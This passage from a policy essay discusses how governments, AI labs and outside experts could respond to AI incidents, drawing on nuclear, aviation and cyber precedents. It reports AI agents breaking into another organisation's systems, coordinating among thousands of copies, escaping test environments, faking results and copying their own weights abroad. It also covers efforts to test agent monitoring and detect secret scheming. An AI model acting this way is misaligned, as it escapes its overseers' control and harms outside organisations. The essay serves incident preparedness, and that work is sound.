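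In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out the most detailed version of the first proposal. Under this plan, a developer must write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws.

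Anything that later weakens one of these claims is an incident. The developer must tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary. It then investigates the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

The definition of an incident is the best part of the proposal, because it can reveal a failed safety claim before anyone is hurt. Ortega modelled each part of the regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research. But the plan covers only publicly available models, so it would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega suggests in a footnote that developers could also write safety cases for internal models, and after July 2026 it is hard to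 justify leaving that out.

Critics of agency-led containment fear, with good reason, that it would put officials without expertise in charge. Even OpenAI had trouble finding every running copy of its own model in July, and CISA's loss of staff adds to the concern.

An official can have authority over an emergency response without running the technical work. In an oil spill, the federal coordinator directs the response while contractors operate the boats. An agency could similarly order a lab to stop a model, tell a cloud company to preserve its logs, or have several labs withdraw a dangerous product on the same day. The labs' engineers would decide how to carry out these orders.

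The Kill Switch Act would give federal authorities the most drastic of these powers, which is to order a model stopped. Stopping a model could itself cause harm if hospitals or emergency services relied on it, so the agency would need its own technical staff to judge when to give the order, even if it left the rest to the lab. Lawmakers proposed the separate bill on audits days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to an article republished by Representative Lieu's office.

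### A federal investigator

Arnold and Llerena want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. They point out that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI.

Limits on the investigating body's powers would protect developers' legitimate interests. An investigation would need a clear trigger and would cover only that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a lab did not face several inquiries at once.

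The NTSB doesn't need to employ every expert itself, because it usually invites the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical staff to an investigation while it keeps control of the findings. The same arrangement would suit an investigation at an AI lab, where only the company's own engineers may understand some of the systems.

METR's testimony supports this proposal, though the inquiry behind it relied on consent. Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The public normally gets far less detail than this. He argued in his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

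OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover some of those facts, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. An investigator with subpoena power could have tested that claim. The hearing also relied on consent, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley.

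Limits on an investigation's scope could recreate some of these gaps. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures, which may begin long before an incident. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports suggesting that people had warned OpenAI that its way of training models could lead to something like the July breach. An investigator limited to the events of July would have had trouble following up on those warnings. METR has asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

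It is also hard to decide which incidents should trigger an investigation. By the time METR made that request, it had documented 44 cases in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An investigator that acted only after a death would have skipped the Hugging Face breach, but one that examined every case would need a large staff. A sensible compromise would be to investigate any incident in which a model gains access to another organisation's systems, and to collect short reports on the rest.

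### Would labs hide more?

The other common objection to compulsion is that labs would conceal problems to avoid punishment. Hoefer notes that a frank incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI published its detailed account of the breach in August, and on 29 September a legal advocacy group sued it under California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction, not damages, and OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Other labs may still conclude that being candid about incidents exposes them to lawsuits.

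Reporting laws can also discourage a lab from looking for incidents. The duty to report begins when the lab discovers an incident, so a lab that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report than one that monitors them well. A law that requires reports should therefore require monitoring too.

But labs already stay silent when nothing compels them to speak, as Google did until a newspaper approached it. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee, worried at the hearing that many incidents might never become public. Anthropic, by contrast, told the government about its visa applications without being asked. A legal duty to report would probably matter most at labs that would prefer not to disclose their failures, and change little at those that already do.

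Lawmakers can require honest reports while making them less risky for labs. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American law goes further after air crashes by keeping the NTSB's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. According to Hoefer, the research organisation GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports. Requiring labs to notify one agency quickly, while limiting how others may use the notice, would answer most of this objection. Immunity for the incident itself would go too far, because a careless lab should still pay for the damage it causes.

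### China's emergency system

China has approached AI emergencies through a system it built for other disasters. Since the early 2000s it has used a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems" to assign responsibilities, mobilise resources and require preparation. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness.
2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
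4. Recovery and reconstruction.

In February 2025 a new Chinese national plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas to monitor. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what to do in each of four phases of the response.

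Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, propose that regulators require the most advanced AI developers to adopt safety policies in which worrying test results trigger stronger safeguards. Many leading AI companies already have such policies. Regulators would also require tests for catastrophic risks.

The proposal fits the first two phases well, but outside help mostly belongs in the third. The researchers compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they knowingly leave much of the emergency response to others. They also acknowledge that China's current AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

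China still has an advantage over the United States, because its officials have used the same four phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In an AI emergency, they would at least share a vocabulary and know roughly who was supposed to act. A Chinese lab would probably also find it harder than an American one to refuse the state's help. That could shorten the argument over accepting it, but managers who expect the state to take over may be slower to admit that they have a problem.

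The public knows little about how Chinese labs prepare for AI incidents. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it has not published the results. If one of those models escaped onto servers in another country, that country's responders might have to ask Beijing what the model could do.

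## Would a government accept help from abroad, even from a rival state?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government has promised to send experts, accept them or pay for them. States settled such questions for nuclear accidents forty years ago, and more recently for some cyberattacks, so the drafters of a treaty on AI emergencies would have earlier agreements to copy.

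### The nuclear convention, from request to departure

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, states adopted a convention in Vienna on helping one another after nuclear accidents and other radiation emergencies. They were probably able to act so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already been developing guidelines for such help. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the convention's text.

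A country that needs help after a nuclear accident may ask another country directly or go through the IAEA, even if the accident happened elsewhere. A country under a radioactive cloud from a neighbour's reactor can therefore use the same procedure as the neighbour. The AI equivalent would be a government asking for help because a foreign lab's runaway model was attacking its hospitals.

The request must state what kind of help the country needs and how much. Where practical, it must also include enough information for the helper to judge what it can do. If the requester can't yet specify what it needs, the two countries work it out together. This rule would suit a lab that knew its agents were operating somewhere without authorization but didn't know anything more.

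The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires a country that receives a request for help to say promptly whether it can help, to what extent and on what terms. It may decline. Each country must also keep a contact point available at all hours, with authority to make requests and accept offers. Britain could find no such contact in Moscow when the *Kursk* sank.

The requester directs the work on its own territory. The helper consults the requester and then names someone to supervise the staff and equipment it has sent.

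Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn and use it only for the agreed help. This is stricter than the American utilities' agreement, which lets a helper use what it learns to defend its own network. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a foreign model would probably check its own country's models for the same flaw, even if it had agreed not to. An AI treaty would do better to allow this explicitly.

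A helper may work for free, and must consider the needs of developing countries, among other things, when deciding whether to do so. Otherwise, the requester promptly repays the helper's costs, unless the helper agrees to delay or waive payment.

The requester must also let the helpers in and out, and protect them from arrest and legal action over their work. These protections cover only people the requester has accepted, so it can turn away anyone it suspects of being a spy.

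Under the convention, unless the helpers commit wilful misconduct, the host country agrees not to sue them for injuries or property damage they cause there, to handle claims from other people, and to cover the helpers' losses from those claims. This goes further than American oil-spill law, which leaves responders open to claims for personal injury and gross negligence. But a country can reject these rules when it joins the convention, or refuse to apply them in cases of gross negligence, so a helper needs to know what its host has accepted.

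After consulting the other, either side can ask in writing at any time to end the help, and the two then arrange an orderly finish. The convention requires the host to return the helper's equipment but has no rule about deleting data. That omission mattered little in 1986, but an AI lab would want to agree on such a rule before letting outside helpers in.

### A register of experts

Countries that join the convention must tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could lend, within the limits of their capabilities. They can do this through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), which began in 2000. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists decontamination advice, estimates of people's radiation doses, and analysis of soil, water and food among the services countries can register.

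When the United Arab Emirates joined, Gulf Today (2024) reported that 43 countries had registered by March 2024. The Emirates put forward its nuclear regulator, a nuclear power company, a quality-control body and two hospitals. The Emirati authorities would still need to approve their help each time, so an entry on the register shows what a country could send but does not commit the country to sending it.

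The network also practises requesting and offering help. In March 2019, 39 countries and three international organisations spent three days doing so in simulated emergencies, according to Harvey of the IAEA.

Georgia requested outside help in January 2002, after three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia found two hot metal canisters and slept beside them for warmth. The canisters contained radioactive strontium from abandoned Soviet generators. With the IAEA's support, Georgian workers retrieved the canisters in early February, taking very short turns to limit their exposure. Two of the men needed treatment abroad, one in France and the other in Russia. One recovered, but the other died in 2004.

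Georgia accepted Russian medical care for a dying man even though its relations with Russia were already tense. It had to reveal very little, mainly medical records and where the men had found the canisters. Strontium behaves the same way everywhere, so foreign specialists could help without learning any Georgian secrets.

Countries also have selfish reasons to join the register. A Brazilian official told the IAEA that helping others teaches Brazil's own responders and lets them show their expertise. Pride can make some governments keen to offer help, even though it can also make a government slow to ask for it.

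### Foreign help after cyberattacks

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is closer to what the victims of an AI incident would need. It is made up of private security companies that the European Union hires in advance to help with serious cyberattacks, under its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025.

Member states' cyber authorities and the team that protects the EU's own institutions can ask for help from the reserve. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assesses their requests and must answer within 48 hours. Some associated countries outside the EU may also ask, but their requests go to the European Commission. The EU pays for the help and gave ENISA €36 million to run the reserve for three years.

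A hospital cannot call the reserve itself. Its national authority must make the request and describe the organisation under attack, the likely effects and what it has already done. This reveals more than a plain request for help but much less than full access to a network. The member state receives a company's staff instead of another government's officers, which should reduce its fear of espionage. But the 48-hour limit is too long for some AI incidents, including the weekend attack on Hugging Face.

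Costa Rica had no such reserve in April 2022, when a criminal group called Conti attacked its finance ministry and then other public bodies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped. Spain supplied software that could stop ransomware from running.

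The government refused to pay, and its tax and customs systems were down for weeks. On 31 May a second group attacked the public health service, which shut down its computers. Foreign help had not made the country safe by then, although the damage might have been worse without it.

Costa Rica could install Spain's software without telling Spanish officials much about its networks. Investigating the break-in required someone to read the ministry's records, which would show how its systems worked and where they were weak. But Conti had already stolen the ministry's files and was publishing them, so the government had fewer secrets left to protect. A lab whose model has escaped with its weights might reason the same way.

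Some governments go further and invite a foreign military onto their networks. US Cyber Command sends "hunt forward" teams to look for intruders on the networks of friendly countries that ask. One went to Albania after Iranian hackers attacked its government in 2022. The United States learns its adversaries' methods early, and the host accepts that American officers will see its systems. Albania is a NATO ally and had good reason to fear Iran more than the United States, but China or Russia would be very unlikely to accept the same offer.

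### Which AI incidents should other countries hear about?

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose checking an incident in this order:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Is it outside the scheme's scope, as military uses are?
3. Does it involve stolen model weights, a developer's loss of control, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons? If so, escalate immediately.
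4. Is it a single event or part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm falls below the threshold, would containing the incident still require several countries?
7. Could any irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it happened?
8. Did a near miss reveal a danger that other developers or countries share?

The third check is the most useful, because a lab whose weights have been stolen usually can't see what the thief does with them. If the law requires proof of harm first, other countries may learn of the theft too late to prevent that harm. California's law has this weakness, because it covers stolen weights only after a death or injury.

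If applied strictly, the same check could have triggered an alert to other countries on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service. But labs may have many similar, smaller episodes, and foreign officials would soon stop reading the warnings if they received one for each. A better rule would be to alert other countries immediately when a model, its weights or the harm may have left the lab's own network, and to let the home government handle other incidents.

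When Gomez and Machado tested their scheme against real incidents, they found that some state-run influence campaigns had left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists had noticed them. Labs and governments therefore need to warn each other, because a foreign government may learn what a lab's model is doing before the lab does.

### Who would pick up the phone?

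In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) look at what governments could prepare while they still disagree about AI. They doubt that Washington and Beijing will accept binding limits soon. The United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain its AI industry, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. China's objection applies just as much to a foreign rescue team.

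They recommend building links between technical experts in different countries and crisis lines between decision-makers. They cite the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, in which experts could work together outside the constraints of normal diplomacy. An AI engineer can tell a foreign colleague which server address to search for, but would need a minister's permission to share anything secret. Governments therefore need both kinds of link, and the officials on the crisis line need to know which engineers to call.

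Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to draft agreements that they can adopt quickly in a crisis. The United States had a full draft of an agreement to cut gases called HFCs years before countries agreed to do so in 2016. The nuclear convention, which quickly followed Chernobyl, is an even better example for emergency help.

National AI safety institutes are the obvious source of the experts. They already test models together, and some have access to labs' unreleased models. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them formal roles in a crisis and the funding to carry out those roles.

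The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London of 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of AI companies and safety institutes. They noted that the institutes have much of the technical expertise but cannot compel companies to do anything, while regulators have the power but often lack the expertise. This division is a serious weakness for regulation, but in an emergency the institutes' lack of power could be an advantage, because a lab will talk more freely to a foreign expert who cannot fine it.

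The participants also noted that many organisations have response plans they have never tested, and staff who have forgotten their training or never had any. These organisations would find it hard to use foreign help.

Most participants favoured common international practices for managing incidents. Others replied that countries differ too much in their institutions and risk tolerance. The Future Society recommends secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and national systems that can connect without being identical. The nuclear convention supports this compromise, since countries with very different nuclear laws can use the same request procedure.

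### Where Washington and Beijing stand

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | During a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces plans for a protocol to keep powerful models from dangerous non-state groups. |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. |
| 25–26 September | After a summit in Washington, both governments announce a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. |
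| 2 October | News reports describe Trump rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety. |
| 10 November | Bessent confirms the agreement to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and take different positions on AI rules. |

The May plan was about misuse by groups that neither government controls (Bessent, quoted in Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such groups threaten both countries, so their misuse of AI was an easy place to start. The September proposal was more ambitious because it covered failures that each side would rather hide. The negotiators kept American controls on chip exports out of those talks (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This was wise, since a dispute over chips could easily have prevented an agreement about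 emergencies.

Beijing accepted within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the channel in almost the same words, except that Washington called the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

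Trump's later remarks make the agreement look less secure. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported his refusal less than a week after the summit. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

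Trump's position still leaves room for the channel, because a president can oppose joint rules for AI companies and also want to know if a Chinese model is attacking American banks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent continued to support the channel in November and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

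The two countries have only agreed to build a channel, and few details are public. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

### Would anyone answer?

The best-known crisis line connected Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and an American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises". In 1998 the United States and China announced a similar line between their presidents.

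The Chinese line has a much worse record. The newsletter logogram reports in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. China also left a separate defence line unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. Calls on that line require 48 hours' notice.

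logogram concludes that AI needs its own channel, with faster procedures and staff who can judge what a technical report means. This would solve the problems of speed and expertise. It would not make Beijing answer if Chinese leaders preferred silence, as they probably did in 1999 and 2001, when they were angry with Washington and may not have settled on a response.

Regular contact might help more than better equipment. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Engineers who exchanged test messages every month would at least know who to expect on the other end. A government could still suspend the meetings during a dispute over Taiwan,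 when misreading an AI incident would be most dangerous.

Semafor reported in May that even some supporters of US–China talks on AI were wary of trusting China, and that sceptics thought the talks could backfire. These doubts are reasonable, but they count more against some kinds of help than others.

### Could a rival's help be a trap?

A foreign team might spy, and this objection is close to decisive when a leading lab is asking for help and the team comes from a rival state. American labs already share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models, so they are very unlikely to let engineers sent by Beijing read their internal records. The nuclear convention lets a host vet its visitors and restricts what they may do with what they learn. Those rules are good enough for a radiologist from a friendly country, but they would do little to stop an intelligence service that had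 chosen the visitor and planned to ignore them.

An offer might also be a probe for information. Suppose Beijing offers to help with an incident that Washington has not announced. If American officials accept, they confirm that something is wrong, but Beijing may learn almost as much from a long silence followed by a nervous refusal. A standard reply would reveal less. The contact point could thank every sender, ask for any technical evidence and say nothing about whether an incident exists. This works only if officials send the same reply when nothing is happening.

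Asking a rival for help also reveals that a lab is in trouble, and perhaps which defences failed. The rival could use the moment to steal something or overtake the lab. This is a strong argument for asking an ally instead when the incident is confined to one lab's servers.

The reason to stay silent is much weaker once the harm has crossed the border. If an American lab's agents were breaking into Chinese companies, the victims would see the attacks, and the Chinese government might mistake them for a US government operation. Staying silent would then be more dangerous than admitting that a lab had made a mistake.

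Beijing would have reason to doubt the admission, since a real attacker might also claim to have had an accident. Washington could make its claim more believable by handing over the addresses of the servers the agents were using and the passwords they had stolen. This information would help China stop the agents even if Chinese officials didn't believe the explanation, so a real attacker would be reluctant to share it.

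### Help that needs no visit

A lab can benefit from some kinds of foreign help without giving outsiders access. Hugging Face did not need any contact with China to use a Chinese open-weight model after the July break-in.

| Help from another country | What the requester reveals | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a model is attacking foreign targets | Nothing, if the other country speaks first | The warning could be false |
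| Indicators of attack, such as server addresses or the signatures of malicious files | Very little, because it can search its own records in private | The sender may expose how it detected the attack |
| Blocking an account or shutting down a server | The account or server, and some evidence | Innocent customers may lose service |
| A visiting team | Internal records, staff and the layout of its systems | Espionage |

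Indicators are the easiest help to accept from a rival because the recipient doesn't have to trust the sender. If China told the United States that a certain network address was controlling runaway agents, American labs could look for that address in their own logs. A false tip would waste only a few hours. A vague warning that a model had become dangerous would be much harder to check, and a rival could invent one to make a lab withdraw a successful product. The US–China channel would therefore be more useful if alerts had to include something the other side could test.

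Blocking an account requires more trust, because a company has to act on another country's evidence. A Chinese cloud company might reasonably refuse to cut off a customer on the US government's word alone. But it could do its own check of the account and suspend it without sending the customer's data abroad. That would stop the attacks, which is all the American lab needs in the first hour.

This kind of help becomes much riskier if the server holds the model itself. Suppose an American model copies its weights to a rented computer in China. The Chinese authorities can order the hosting company to shut the computer down, but Washington would have to tell them where it was, and the Chinese authorities could copy the weights before deleting them. American officials might instead quietly ask the hosting company to shut it down. They might also try to wipe the computer remotely, but China could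 treat that as a cyberattack.

If an American model that could do serious harm were on a computer in China, Washington should give Beijing the computer's address and accept that China may copy the model's weights. Each hour American officials spent deciding would give the model time to copy itself somewhere else, and Chinese investigators might find it anyway. China could let American experts watch a technician erase the computer, but the experts could not be sure that nobody had copied the weights before they arrived.

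## What can be arranged before an incident?

Much of the delay in an emergency comes from questions that people could have settled months earlier, such as who may read a lab's records and who can let them in. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI settled some of these questions when they gave embedded assessors standing access. The assessors' job is to judge risks in ordinary times, but their access could also help in an emergency.

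### The access that labs have granted

Until then, outside testers usually got access to a model late in development and only briefly. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

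Anthropic promised in September to give outsiders access much earlier, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material was commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

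Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories, so it could still remove important evidence by interpreting them broadly.

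METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

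OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
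| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before anyone published them. A short delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but it also gives the company time to prepare its side of the story.

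Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

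Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and provides devices, workspace and computing power, but pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which of them OpenAI refused. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

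These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company had retreated from its pledge. In early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

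### Would these terms work in an emergency?

Transluce's published terms don't mention emergencies. OpenAI's list of protocols covers the scope of the work, a secure workspace, disputes, talks with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but has no heading for incidents. Anthropic presented METR's access as a way to assess risk and make the company publicly accountable. An assessor who is on site when an incident begins therefore probably has no agreed role in the response.

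The existing terms would still save time. OpenAI has already approved Transluce's people and will give them devices, so it could skip the slowest checks if it asked them to read one more set of records. But the published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to answer a request for more access, and the six-week visit that starts in early December ends in mid-January. Transluce expects to return for a broader assessment in early 2027. If an incident happened between the two visits, its staff would be back in their own office.

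It is harder to decide whether the people who judge a lab should also help it. The two jobs are sometimes compatible. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new ones. The work helped OpenAI repair the system and gave the public an outside opinion of it.

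An assessor who helps during an emergency may later have to judge her own advice, such as a recommendation to leave a suspect model running overnight. An auditor under the White House accord would have the same problem. If the assessor saw evidence while working under the lab's lawyers, the lab could also argue that she isn't allowed to publish it.

OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by asking Goodfire to help and leaving METR to judge the response. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role already looked like contract work for OpenAI, which makes it a natural helper but a weak independent judge. Anthropic could ask two of its six METR assessors to help and keep them out of any later report, though their colleagues would then be judging them. If no one else is available on the first night, the lab should take the assessor's help and find another judge, because the harm is urgent and the report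 can wait.

### What an emergency-help agreement would need

An agreement for emergencies would have to settle nine things. On each, a lab gives something up whichever way it chooses.

| Term | One option and its cost | The other option and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed event: brings false alarms | The lab's own judgement: brings late calls |
| Who can ask and accept | Duty staff: may expose secrets over a minor fault | Executives: may be asleep, or worried about embarrassment |
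| Access | Broad from the start: exposes more than helpers need | In steps: costs time whenever helpers need more |
| Direction and control | The lab: can steer helpers away from awkward evidence | An outsider: may break systems it does not understand |
| Secrecy | Helpers use what they learn only for this incident: others stay exposed to the same flaw | Helpers may also protect others: trade secrets may spread |
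| Liability | The lab covers helpers' honest mistakes: could face a huge bill | Helpers bear their own risk: the careful ones may stay away |
| Payment | The lab pays: the helper looks less independent | The helper works for free: few organisations can afford to |
| Publication | The helper may publish: the lab may hesitate to call | The lab decides: the public hears only its account |
| End date | A fixed day: helpers may leave too early | When the lab declares the incident over: accounts may stay open for months |

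A lab can ease the first trade-off by setting a lower threshold for telephoning the helper than for giving it access. If harm may have spread beyond the lab's network and staff can't explain it within four hours, the manager on duty must call the helper. A false alarm then takes about an hour of each side's time. The manager needs authority to call without waiting for an executive, and the helper needs someone on duty who can commit staff, like the coordinators in the utilities' agreement.

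Access could then widen in four steps:

1. The helper receives a summary of the incident and a list of warning signs to look for.
2. The helper reads records on the lab's own machines.
3. The helper questions the model in an isolated workspace.
4. The helper changes something in the lab's systems while an employee watches.

The manager could approve the first two steps, and an executive could approve the others. The executive should have to answer within an hour, because emergency help can't wait until morning. No step would require copying the model weights.

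The lab should normally keep direction and control, because its engineers know what else might fail when someone shuts a system down. To stop the lab from steering helpers away from bad news, the agreement could require it to keep a written record of every request for evidence it refuses. A committee of the lab's board would receive the record, as OpenAI's committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

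OpenAI's rule about employee conversations would be awkward in an emergency, when outside helpers learn much of what they know by talking to tired engineers. If the lab could later decline to confirm what those engineers said, a public account might omit the most important decisions. The agreement could require someone to write down important statements as they are made and give both sides a week to correct them. Employees might speak less freely when their words are recorded, so the lab would have to promise not to punish them for honest answers.

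The remaining terms can be short. Until a law gives AI helpers responder immunity, the lab would promise to cover their honest mistakes. It would provide computing power and equipment directly. This also suits METR, which takes no payment for assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Helpers could use technical warning signs to protect other organisations, but not what they learned about training. Every account would close automatically after 14 days unless both sides renewed it. Either side could end the work earlier in writing, as under the nuclear convention.

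### One incident, with and without an agreement

A hypothetical incident shows how much time such an agreement might save. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a lab's monitoring system raises an alarm because some of the lab's agents may be operating on other companies' systems. The lab needs three outside experts to help locate them. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, and hours are counted from the alarm.

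| Step | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide to seek help | Hours 0–14 | Hours 0–4 |
| They find someone who can provide it | Hours 14–19 | Hours 4–5 |
| Lawyers review the terms | Hours 19–35 | Hours 5–6 |
| The lab vets the helpers | Hours 35–43 | Hours 6–7 |
| It opens accounts and issues devices | Hours 43–49 | Hours 7–8 |
| It gathers and transfers records | Hours 49–58 | Hours 8–11 |
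| It briefs the helpers | Hours 58–60 | Hours 11–13 |
| The helpers work on the incident | Hours 60–72 | Hours 13–72 |

With the agreement in place, the manager on duty calls the helper's emergency number at hour 4, because her staff still can't explain the alarm. An hour later, the helper has committed three people. A lawyer confirms that the signed terms apply and lists the systems that must stay closed. The lab vetted these people months ago, so it only checks their identities and asks about new conflicts of interest, then activates their existing accounts.

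Gathering the records takes three hours, because staff have practised separating customers' files from the rest. After a two-hour briefing, the helpers begin at 3 p.m. on Saturday. If they need 20 hours to find all the agents, they finish at hour 33, on Sunday morning. They then have 39 of the 72 hours left to check their work, warn the affected companies and hand over to the lab's own staff.

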